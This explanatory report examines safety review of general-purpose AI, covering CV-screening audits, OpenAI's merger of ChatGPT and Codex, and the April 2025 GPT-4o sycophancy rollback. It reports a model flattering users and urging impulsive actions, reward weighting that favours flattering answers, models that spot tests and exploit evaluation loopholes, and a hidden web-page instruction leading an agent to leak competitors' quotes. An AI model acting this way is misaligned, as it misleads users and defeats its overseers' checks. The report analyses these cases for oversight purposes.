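# Accountability and safety review when one AI system serves many uses

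## What changes when one AI system replaces many specialised ones

A general-purpose AI model is a trained network that can do many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. One such model may draft a letter, correct a computer program, explain a blood test and redraw a photograph. Most of the AI systems that banks, employers and public offices used in the 2010s could do only one task, such as scoring loan applications or sorting CVs. Companies and regulators learned to check each system against its own task, and much current law and company practice still relies on those checks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that the checks are based on the assumption that a system has one purpose, and that they are much less effective when a single model serves hundreds.

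### Model, system and product

People tend to use one name for the model, the system and the product behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant. The model is the trained network. To make the system, OpenAI combines the model with standing instructions on how to behave, filters that block some requests and answers, tools such as web search, and the screen where people type. The product is what OpenAI offers under a name, with plans and prices. OpenAI can replace the model in a product, or use the same model in another product with different instructions and tools, and either change can alter what a user gets.

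Anthropic (2026) concludes that how much users leave for its AI assistant, Claude, to decide probably depends more on the product they use than on the underlying model. Anthropic offers Claude as an ordinary chat, a work assistant called Cowork and a programming tool called Claude Code. It rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much the user left for the AI to decide. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, and the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations that ran on the same model, Sonnet. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork but a single human prompt in Claude Code. People choose which product to open, so some of the gap may come from who they are and what they want that day.

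The developer is the organisation that trains a model and makes it available. The EU AI Act's term for this role is "provider". The deployer is the organisation or person that puts a system to a particular use. If a clinic builds an appointment helper on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer and the clinic is the deployer. OpenAI fills both roles when it offers ChatGPT directly to the public, although users choose what to use it for and can change that at any moment. Wang and colleagues place adapters and integrators between the developer and the deployer. Adapters fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further for a particular field, and integrators build the model into an application.

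The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for both models and systems. This is convenient, but it blurs a distinction that matters when someone asks whether a company tested the model or the system.

### How a reviewer checks a system with one task

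The developers of a task-specific system start with a task they can specify. They collect past cases, each with inputs and a correct answer, and train the system to reproduce the answers. They keep some cases out of training, and reviewers test the system by comparing its answers on those cases with the correct ones.

According to Wang and colleagues, this arrangement gives testing three properties. What to test for is obvious, because the training task already defines success. Reviewers can scope the test properly, because they know what inputs the system will receive and what it is for. A second team can reproduce the result using the same cases and measures.

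In a hypothetical example, an employer wants a CV screener for office jobs. The developer holds back 1,000 old applications for which the employer's interviewers have recorded whether each applicant was qualified. The screener then picks people for interview.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 192 | 108 | 300 |
| Picked by the screener | 210 | 90 | 300 |
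| Qualified and picked | 168 | 72 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Selection rate | 35% | 22.5% | 30% |
| Share of the qualified who were picked | 87.5% | 66.7% | 80% |

Accuracy is the share of all applications that the screener gets right. It picks 240 of the 300 qualified people and turns down 640 of the 700 others, so its accuracy is (240 + 640) / 1,000, or 88%. The selection rate is the share of each group that it picks, which is 35% for group A (210 of 600) and 22.5% for group B (90 of 400). The lower rate divided by the higher is 0.64. If the employer decided beforehand that neither group's rate may fall below four-fifths of the other's, the screener fails that test even though it is 88% accurate.

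From the table, the developer can also see that the problem lies in the screener's errors. Group B has a slightly smaller share of qualified applicants, 27% against 32%, but a perfect screener would still pass the employer's rule, with a ratio of 0.84. This screener rejects a third of the qualified applicants in group B but only an eighth of those in group A, a difference that barely shows in the two accuracy figures. But if the interviewers marked group B down unfairly, the "right answers" have the same bias, and the test will miss it however the figures are analysed.

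The reviewer here also knows the employer, the jobs and what a recruiter does with the list. Developer and deployer often build such a system together, as Wang and colleagues point out, so both can foresee most of the ways it might do harm. If the employer later uses it on applications for warehouse work, that use is clearly outside what the review covered. Laws that require audits and impact assessments, such as New York City's local rules and the EU AI Act, were developed around systems that reviewers could examine in this way.

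### The same questions put to a general assistant

A recruiter might instead skip the screener, paste forty CVs into a general assistant and ask for the best five. The assistant will probably produce a list, even if nobody has tested it for that job.

A general-purpose model used to screen CVs very likely comes with no standard for judging how well it does so, since nobody trained it to choose applicants. Developers give such a model its basic training by having it predict missing or upcoming words in enormous amounts of text. This teaches it a great deal about language but doesn't give reviewers a measure of success for any single use. Evaluators therefore measure broad abilities such as reasoning, or broad tendencies such as bias, often with sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues judge that the link between such scores and success at a specific real task is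 often "quite tenuous". Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture, which suggests that a high score on a hard task doesn't guarantee success on an easier one.

The answers are also harder to evaluate. A screening system can err in two ways, by selecting the wrong applicant or rejecting the right one. An assistant returns free text, so it can also invent a degree or make an unprompted remark about the applicant's age. Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, trace much of the difficulty of assuring fairness, safety and truthfulness to this open-ended output.

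Some harms are an exception because they are specific and severe enough to test for in the bare model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Wang and colleagues themselves accept rules tied to a model's technical properties as a last resort for risks this serious (whether law should generally regulate models or uses is a separate dispute). No such test exists for the recruiter's request, or for nearly everything else people type into an assistant.

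#### What people use it for

A safety review that covered every use would need a list of uses, and the closest thing available is the developers' own data. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. Each month OpenAI samples a million messages from adults on consumer accounts, and a language model sorts them into 23 narrow labels and then seven broad topics. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) examines the release of October 26, 2026.

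| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, whatever the topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that looking things up accounts for about another fifth, roughly level with writing. The sample has large gaps. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and probably underrepresents business and technical use, according to *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026). The drop in programming may therefore partly reflect programmers moving to another tool. The evidence is clearer for the Free plan, where about three-quarters of requests had nothing to do with work (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT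 work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

If a developer had weighted a set of test questions by usage in July 2024, a third of the set would have covered writing and a fiftieth would have covered images. By September 2026, images' share of usage had more than quadrupled. Usage also changes within the week. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends, with more emotional support and medical questions.

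Even a correct set of weights would leave the headings, and the headings are very wide. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, notes that OpenAI's label for information-seeking takes in symptoms, celebrity trivia and points of law alike. A wrong answer about a film star and a wrong answer about chest pain land in the same column. Finer labels bring a different problem, which is that no handful of tasks dominates. The ten commonest tasks on Claude's website made up only 19% of its traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Had Anthropic tested those ten to perfection, it would have tested about a fifth of what people were doing. (That overstates the gap a little, since tasks share skills, and a model that summarises contracts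 well will probably manage leases.)

People also change how they use an assistant over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) sorted messages into 53 kinds of task and found that, within six months of signing up, people had doubled the number of kinds they had tried. The participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) began with a narrow set of uses and drifted towards sensitive, high-stakes ones. If that pattern is common, the riskier uses tend to come after users have grown comfortable with the assistant, and some time after its release.

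A reviewer of a general assistant also can't assume much about who reads its answers. A CV screener's output goes to a recruiter, who may notice mistakes. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) examined more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 43.5% of the messages tied to a particular occupation concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's own. A shop owner who asks the assistant about a contract clause because she has no lawyer is badly placed to catch its mistakes.

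#### Why results do not carry over

Finally, tests are hard to repeat because the model's behaviour depends on how people instruct it and set it up. Two recruiters at the same company may get different lists from the same forty CVs if one writes "pick the five best" and the other writes "reject anyone without enough experience". Their employer may also have added standing instructions or fine-tuned the model on its past hires. Wang and colleagues argue that such choices can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task, and evaluators can try only a few of them. They borrow the term "framing trap" for the mistake of testing the technology alone, without the people, habits and institutions that determine what it does in practice.

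Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model will behave elsewhere.

An employer could regain most of the old certainty by choosing one version of one model, writing one instruction, restricting the system to office jobs and testing it on the 1,000 held-out applications. That would be a sensible review, and it fits Wang and colleagues' advice that regulators should look at applications and their consequences. But the deployer now has to do this work instead of the developer, and the developer's next update can undo it. A recruiter working alone, who uses the model in a browser to review forty CVs, has no held-out applications and may not realise that she has deployed anything.

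### A review by use, and what became of it

Microsoft has run a company-wide review of AI by use since 2019, under the name Sensitive Uses. Its Office of Responsible AI advises a product team when some foreseeable use or misuse meets one of three triggers, which Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* sets out with examples:

- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare;
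- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory;
- a threat to human rights, as with computer vision in public spaces that could restrict the right to assemble.

The CV screener would meet the first trigger. Reviewers typically saw an AI system together with its intended use, and they could object to the use without objecting to the system. In 2023, Microsoft said it had declined to build or deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

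These triggers no longer help anyone decide which releases need a closer look when the system is a general assistant, because every release sets off all of them. People will foreseeably ask it to rank job applicants, and they will ask it about suicide. Nearly one in five health conversations with Microsoft's own Copilot assistant involve a person assessing their own symptoms.

The programme has survived and is busier than ever. It has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, and over 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came in the twelve months to June 2026. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers, about a fifth of those in healthcare and life sciences, and they presumably look much like the reviews of 2019. More than 30% concerned agents and similar software that carries out tasks with some independence, where the worry attaches to an ability. A Microsoft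 case study describes how the team took Copilot's memory through a Sensitive Uses review, though memory is a feature that runs through whatever a person happens to be doing. (All these figures count submissions. They measure the programme's workload, and say nothing of how often it refused.)

Microsoft has also built a second, much larger review channel. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review before release in the same twelve months. Staff answer a short set of factual questions, and the answers automatically route them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft reviews the models themselves too. According to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), these reviews already covered every flagship model added to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI cloud service and every release in its own Phi family. A model on a cloud service has no single use to examine, because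 customers decide later how to use it.

In the past year Microsoft also rebuilt its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. The new version sets requirements for three layers (models, the platform services on which customers build, and finished applications) and has separate chapters for Microsoft's duties as a developer and as a deployer of other companies' AI. Core requirements apply at every layer, and further ones apply in named scenarios, such as frontier models, agents or "sensitive interactions", which cover open-ended conversation with memory and personalisation across sessions. This last scenario describes how a system behaves with a person, and it can arise in homework help as easily as in a conversation about divorce. Microsoft describes the wider change as a move from assessment at release to continuous governance, with monitoring and incident response afterwards. That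 seems right for a system whose uses keep changing, though it also means that some faults will be found only once people are using the product.

### Three questions for any release

For the CV screener, it is easy to say what the company reviewed before release, who decided to release it, and who answers for any harm. The reviewers examined one system on one task. The employer had the test results when it decided to use the system. If the screener keeps rejecting qualified people from group B, neither the employer nor the developer can claim to be surprised, because both knew what it was for.

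With a general assistant, reviewers may have examined the model, one product, or a feature such as memory, and approval of one does not extend to the others. The developer usually decides on release for all uses at once, including those nobody has thought of yet. Responsibility for harm is less settled than review or release. Courts mostly limit liability to harm that a party could have foreseen, and Wang and colleagues expect many uses of a general model to be hard or impossible for its developer to foresee. They argue that developers should still bear responsibility, because developers keep control of the core of the system and everyone further down depends on it. Once one party has fine-tuned the model and another has built it into a product, a court has to work out whose change led to the injury. Older law on the makers of component parts handles this only while the part and the product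 stay distinct.

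## Why OpenAI merged its products

Between August 2025 and late 2026, OpenAI combined a growing collection of models and programs into something close to a single application. It hid the choice of model, put its product teams under one executive and merged its desktop programs. Executives said the main reasons for the later steps were competition, scarce computing power and the cost of running too many products at once. They said much less about how the company would check the combined product for safety.

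### From a menu of models to one application

Until August 2025, people who paid for ChatGPT picked a model from a menu. Some models answered at once and others worked through a problem at length first, but it was hard to tell which did which from names such as GPT-4o and o3. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, replaced the menu with a router, software that chooses a model to answer each message. The name GPT-5 covered several models, mainly a fast one for everyday questions and a slower one for hard problems. A request for a birthday rhyme would normally go to the fast model and a request for help with a proof to the slower one, without users needing to know which model answered.

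The router made ChatGPT simpler to use, but it gave safety reviewers another part to test. Suppose the slower model handles a message about suicidal thoughts with more care than the fast one. That helps only if the router recognises such messages and sends them to the slower model.

OpenAI was launching more products while it simplified the menu. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, lists the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, shopping features for ChatGPT and a planned hardware device. Sora's app briefly reached first place in Apple's App Store before its usage leveled off. An agent mode reportedly lost most of its users because people didn't know what it was for.

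In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, warned staff against "side quests". Within days the Journal reported a plan to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one desktop "superapp", which Simo publicly confirmed. According to Quartz, Codex would first expand to office work beyond programming, ChatGPT and Atlas would join it later, and the phone app would stay separate. An April update began that expansion by letting Codex carry out tasks in the background on a user's computer (Ars Technica, *New Codex features include the ability to use your computer*, 2026).

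Simo went on medical leave in early April, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took over the product organisation, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. In May Brockman took charge of product strategy permanently and put ChatGPT, Codex and the API (the interface other companies use to build on OpenAI's models) into a single product organisation. In a memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*, he wrote that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all". Thibault Sottiaux, the engineer who had built Codex, now led the core product for consumers, businesses and developers. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to products for businesses.

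OpenAI released the merged application on July 9, 2026. Its *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced that the Codex app would become the new ChatGPT desktop app, with Chat, Work and Codex inside it. Work was a new agent that could spend hours on a project across a user's files, email and browser. The app also replaced Atlas, which OpenAI planned to discontinue. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* gave August 9 as the target date.

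On November 2 OpenAI was testing a further merger, of Chat and Work, that leaves Codex separate, as Erard reported in *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave* (2026). Users of the test version no longer pick a tab, because the software selects the tools each request needs, much as the router picked a model in 2025. By late November it had reached only a small group of Pro subscribers, according to Techkoll's *Open AI testar sammanslagna Chat- och Work-flikar i Chat GPT* (2026). OpenAI will retire the old desktop program, now called ChatGPT Classic, on January 30, 2027, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026).

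### The reasons, and who gave them

Much of the executives' reasoning became public as extracts that journalists chose from internal memos and staff meetings. Other explanations come from the journalists themselves and from analysts.

Competition with Anthropic is the best-documented reason for the merger. The Journal reported that Simo told staff Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call". Quartz put Anthropic's share of business spending on AI at 40% in early 2026 and OpenAI's at about 27%, down from roughly half. Claude Code alone was bringing in $2.5 billion a year by February, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*. Anthropic already offered its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork in one desktop app.

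This alone would be a reason to improve Codex, which OpenAI could have done without a merger. Simo explained the merger as a way to join OpenAI's consumer brand to its strongest agentic tools. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that spring and Codex had about 5 million by June, so the merger could put Codex's technology in front of a much larger audience. OpenAI kept this aim after Simo left in July. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cited an unnamed source who said Brockman hoped OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in business adoption.

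Simo also blamed the number of products, writing in her memo that fragmentation was slowing the company down and "making it harder to hit the quality bar we want". Current and former employees likewise described to the Journal a confusing structure in which the Sora team sat in the research department although it ran one of the company's best-known products. These accounts are first-hand, but none includes a measure of how much speed or quality OpenAI lost.

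The merged app did not end the confusion straight away either. At launch, Work conversations started on the web did not appear in the desktop version of Work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted OpenAI's explanation of this arrangement and said it failed to clarify the product. Users now had to choose between tabs instead of separate programs, and four months later OpenAI was testing removing one of the tabs.

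Brockman said on a podcast that OpenAI's supply of computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line". The Next Web treats this shortage as the constraint behind the merger and argues that a company short of resources cannot keep separate teams and plans for products that are becoming alike. Staff had also complained that computing power moved between teams at short notice.

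This reason explains some of OpenAI's decisions better than others. Closing Sora presumably freed a lot of computing power, because the app used so much relative to its revenue. Putting ChatGPT and Codex in one window frees none by itself, and an agent that works for hours will generally use more than a chat reply. But a merged product makes rationing easier. The Decoder reported at the launch that Work draws on the same usage allowance as Codex, and OpenAI warned in November that heavy users of the combined Chat and Work might reach their limits sooner.

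A technical reason also made the merger possible: one general model can improve at many tasks at once. A coding agent opens files, changes something, checks whether the change worked and tries again if it did not. An agent that reconciles a company's month-end accounts does much the same, so progress on the first job plausibly helps with the second. The Decoder guessed in March that work other than coding made up a low single-digit percentage of Codex's use. In July OpenAI counted more than 1 million people who used Codex for such work, out of more than 5 million weekly users, or about a fifth. (The two figures are not quite comparable, since someone who builds one slide deck a week and codes the rest of the time counts fully towards the million.)

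OpenAI's later releases are consistent with this account but don't prove it. The company says GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, improves on its predecessor in coding, operating a computer and professional work. Training in one field may have helped the others, or OpenAI may have trained the model more in all three.

The planned stock market listing has the weakest support as a motive. The Next Web argued in May that investors would find one platform easier to understand than a portfolio of apps. EMARKETER's *OpenAI consolidates product teams around all-in-one AI experiences* said only that competition and revenue pressure "may be accelerating" the restructuring as a listing approached. Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*, relays a Financial Times report that business customers brought in about 40% of revenue and might bring in half by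 the end of the year. That would give OpenAI a reason to favour business tools with or without a listing. Neither Simo nor Brockman gave the listing as a reason in the passages reporters quoted. The inference is reasonable because companies often simplify their products before listing, but it rests mostly on timing.

### How far the merger went

OpenAI has gone further in merging its programs than in giving everyone the same model. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 became available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on the day the merged app appeared, but paying subscribers got a version called Sol while users of the Free and Go plans got one called Terra.

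OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* and *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) show that the differences also exist between parts of the same app. The table omits the small November test.

| | Chat | Work | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Questions, search, conversation | Research, documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Software development |
| Conversation history | Shared with Work | Shared with Chat | Separate |
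| GPT-6.1 Terra, released October 2026 | Not available | Available | Available |

Voice conversations use another model, GPT-Live, and ChatGPT can bring in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a spoken question needs a search or harder reasoning. Business users can again pick a model from a list in Work and Codex, a year after GPT-5 was supposed to make that unnecessary. An employer who asks whether OpenAI has tested "ChatGPT" for some purpose would therefore need to specify the part of the app, the model and the plan.

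OpenAI is also phasing out custom GPTs, which let a customer set up an assistant with its own instructions for one job. They stop working for most affected business customers on December 11, 2026. OpenAI is moving them to plugins, which add instructions and connections to the general assistant. A company that had built a custom GPT for travel expenses can still have a tool for them, but it should test the plugin afresh because the instructions now operate inside a much more capable agent.

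Anthropic has merged its products to the same extent. In September 2026 it combined Claude's chat with Cowork but kept Claude Code separate, as Erard notes. Google has merged less, building its Gemini models into Search and Gmail as well as a separate Gemini app. This has not obviously held Google back. In the year to May 2026, Gemini's share of web traffic to AI services rose from 5.7% to 21.5% while ChatGPT's fell from 86.7% to 64.5%, according to SimilarWeb figures in The Next Web. Google's example shows that a developer can share a model across many uses without merging its products. It does not prove that OpenAI should have kept its apps apart, because Google can promote Gemini through products that people already use every day.

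### What each kind of merger does to safety review

When a developer merges two models into one, it can test the merged model's dangerous abilities once and apply the result to every product that uses it. But abilities that programmers wanted also reach people who only wanted to chat, as happened when GPT-5.4 took on the risk rating of a coding model. A fault in the shared model also spreads to every product, so a reviewer who finds one has to ask about all of them.

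Merging applications can change what a model can reach without changing the model itself. For example, an office manager comparing suppliers' prices with separate programs reads the suppliers' websites in a browser, asks a chatbot for a summary and copies the figures into a spreadsheet herself. In the merged app, one agent can do all of this and email the result to a colleague. If a supplier's web page contains a hidden instruction, such as to email the supplier its competitors' quotes, the agent might obey. Before the merger, the office manager would have had to send that email herself. The browser, the chatbot and the email connection could all pass separate tests without revealing this risk.

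OpenAI has safeguards for such cases. Users decide when the agent needs their approval, employers can restrict which tools it connects to, and a feature called Auto-review uses OpenAI's most advanced models to check important actions before the agent takes them. Checking each action is sensible for an app with no single purpose because nobody has to predict the task in advance, though it relies on the reviewing model detecting problems the acting model missed.

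The test that joins Chat and Work removes another cue, the Work tab, which users open when they want the software to do something. Without it, the software has to infer whether "could we move Thursday's meeting?" is a question or an instruction, and reviewers have to test how often it gets this wrong.

Merging the product teams changes who makes decisions. Safety staff can agree one standard with one set of managers instead of repeating the argument for ChatGPT and Codex. The drawback is that a concern about how the agent handles email, which might once have delayed one product, can now delay an update for hundreds of millions of people. The managers who would have to accept that delay also answer to the executive who ordered the merger.

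### OpenAI's own safety review

OpenAI does not appear to have published an explanation of how it reorganised safety review when it merged its products. Its July announcement describes controls for users and employers, but not who inside the company tested the combined app or who could have stopped it. On the help page for the new desktop app, the company assures workplaces that the new navigation does not change their permissions, security settings or governance controls, but this assurance does not cover OpenAI's own tests.

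The company reorganised its safety staff in the same month. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job grew to cover research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, saying that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn", according to WIRED. The reported extracts do not mention the merger of ChatGPT and Codex.

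Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Chen also wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* refers in general terms to critics who object that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both points can be true. Joining a project early lets safety staff influence how the developer trains a model, which is no longer possible a week before launch. But early influence is a poor substitute for the power to block a launch, and OpenAI has not made clear who holds that power for the merged app.

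In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling The Next Web that the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the two accounts agree that the work is divided by subject. This division suits the few severe harms that reviewers can test for in the model on its own, but it is less useful for errors such as a wrong answer about medicine or a misdirected email.

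Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October addressed their open letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that these bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at the company. OpenAI has not said publicly which of them, if any, reviewed the decision to put ChatGPT and Codex in one application.

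## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: one change reaches every use

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind most of the product at the time. The company expected users to notice little and did not announce the change in advance. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy, and on Monday OpenAI began to withdraw it. Few companies have described a release decision that went wrong in as much detail as OpenAI, which explained the episode twice that week, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

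### How the update passed review

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model and tested that model. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

The change to feedback affected reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

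An extra signal can change what a model learns. For example, someone might say he will quit his job tomorrow to sell candles, and the model might draft a candid answer and a flattering one.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score for user approval | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total if approval counts for 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Total if approval counts for 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

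Once approval counts for more than about 29% of the total, training favours the flattering answer, even though the answers themselves are the same. OpenAI has not published its actual weights. In its early assessment, the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

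Before release, the combined model generally looked good in automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also looked good in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying it with those of people using the old model. Experienced staff also talked to it in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec discouraged it, but nobody had told the testers to look for it and no release test measured it.

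OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because a few experts had a bad feeling about it. The company launched the model because trial users had liked it, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the model. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but a model that had learned to flatter would do well on all three measures. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models in general as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them instead of giving better answers.

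People can also like an answer that leaves them worse off. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) summarises a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair a quarrel. People who feel surer that they are right may well give the advice a thumbs-up.

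### The withdrawal and the new rules

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI made its first repair by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This took effect quickly because it needed no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the update for everyone, including programmers and people writing wedding speeches, whether or not the update had harmed them.

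The May account promised several changes to review:

- Problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (made-up facts) can now block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

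Of OpenAI's promises, the one to let testers' judgement block a launch would have mattered most in April, when the company overruled its testers' warning. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because OpenAI did not say who would weigh a tester's doubts against a good trial result, or how strong those doubts would have to be to stop a launch.

### Why emotional support went unexamined

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

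The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone who wants help with an attack. A user who writes that her whole family is against her has no bad intent and requests nothing that a filter would block. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, but those topics are plainly dangerous. The April model's fault, which OpenAI said included validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, also appeared in conversations that looked ordinary.

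OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the release process. The makers of a counselling app would probably have tested emotional conversations first, since they would have had little else to test. Such conversations were a small part of how people used OpenAI's product.

User trials are bad at finding harm to a small group. Suppose 100,000 people try a new model for a week and 0.15% of them, or 150 people, show signs of planning suicide. Even if all 150 get worse answers than before, the average rating will barely move.

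The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimated what shares of users show possible signs of serious distress in a given week. The Decoder applied those shares to about 800 million weekly users. The table also applies them to the 500 million that OpenAI reported in April, assuming the shares were the same then.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 500 million (April 2025) | Of 800 million (October 2025) |
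|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1,200,000 |

Adding up the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI also warns that its detection system has to allow some false alarms in order to find enough of the real cases. As an illustration with invented error rates (OpenAI gave none), suppose that 1,000 people in every million really are planning suicide. A system that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15%. Nearly half of those would be false alarms, and the system would still miss 200 people who were planning suicide. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, but they do show that an update to its personality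 reaches hundreds of thousands of people at a time of serious distress.

OpenAI's tests of its own later models suggest that the problem outlasted the rollback. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the October version did so 92% of the time. For conversations about emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI wrote the standard and ran the tests, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another on 71–77% of the answers they rated, so the improvement is more informative than the exact scores. The company did not announce until October, six months after the GPT-4o update, that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models.

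OpenAI has also begun to treat these conversations differently from others. In September 2025 it said it would soon send conversations showing acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In May 2026 it described safety summaries, which carry information about risk from one chat to the next. They are limited to self-harm and harm to others, so they would not cover a growing emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has since worked on tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. A California court is coordinating lawsuits over the subject.

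### Why training for one use can change another

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. Training adjusts them to make the answers the developer wants more likely. Developers do not normally reserve some weights for cooking and others for contract law, so an adjustment made for one subject can change answers about another. By contrast, an employer's CV screener and a bank's loan scorer have separate weights, so retraining one cannot affect the other.

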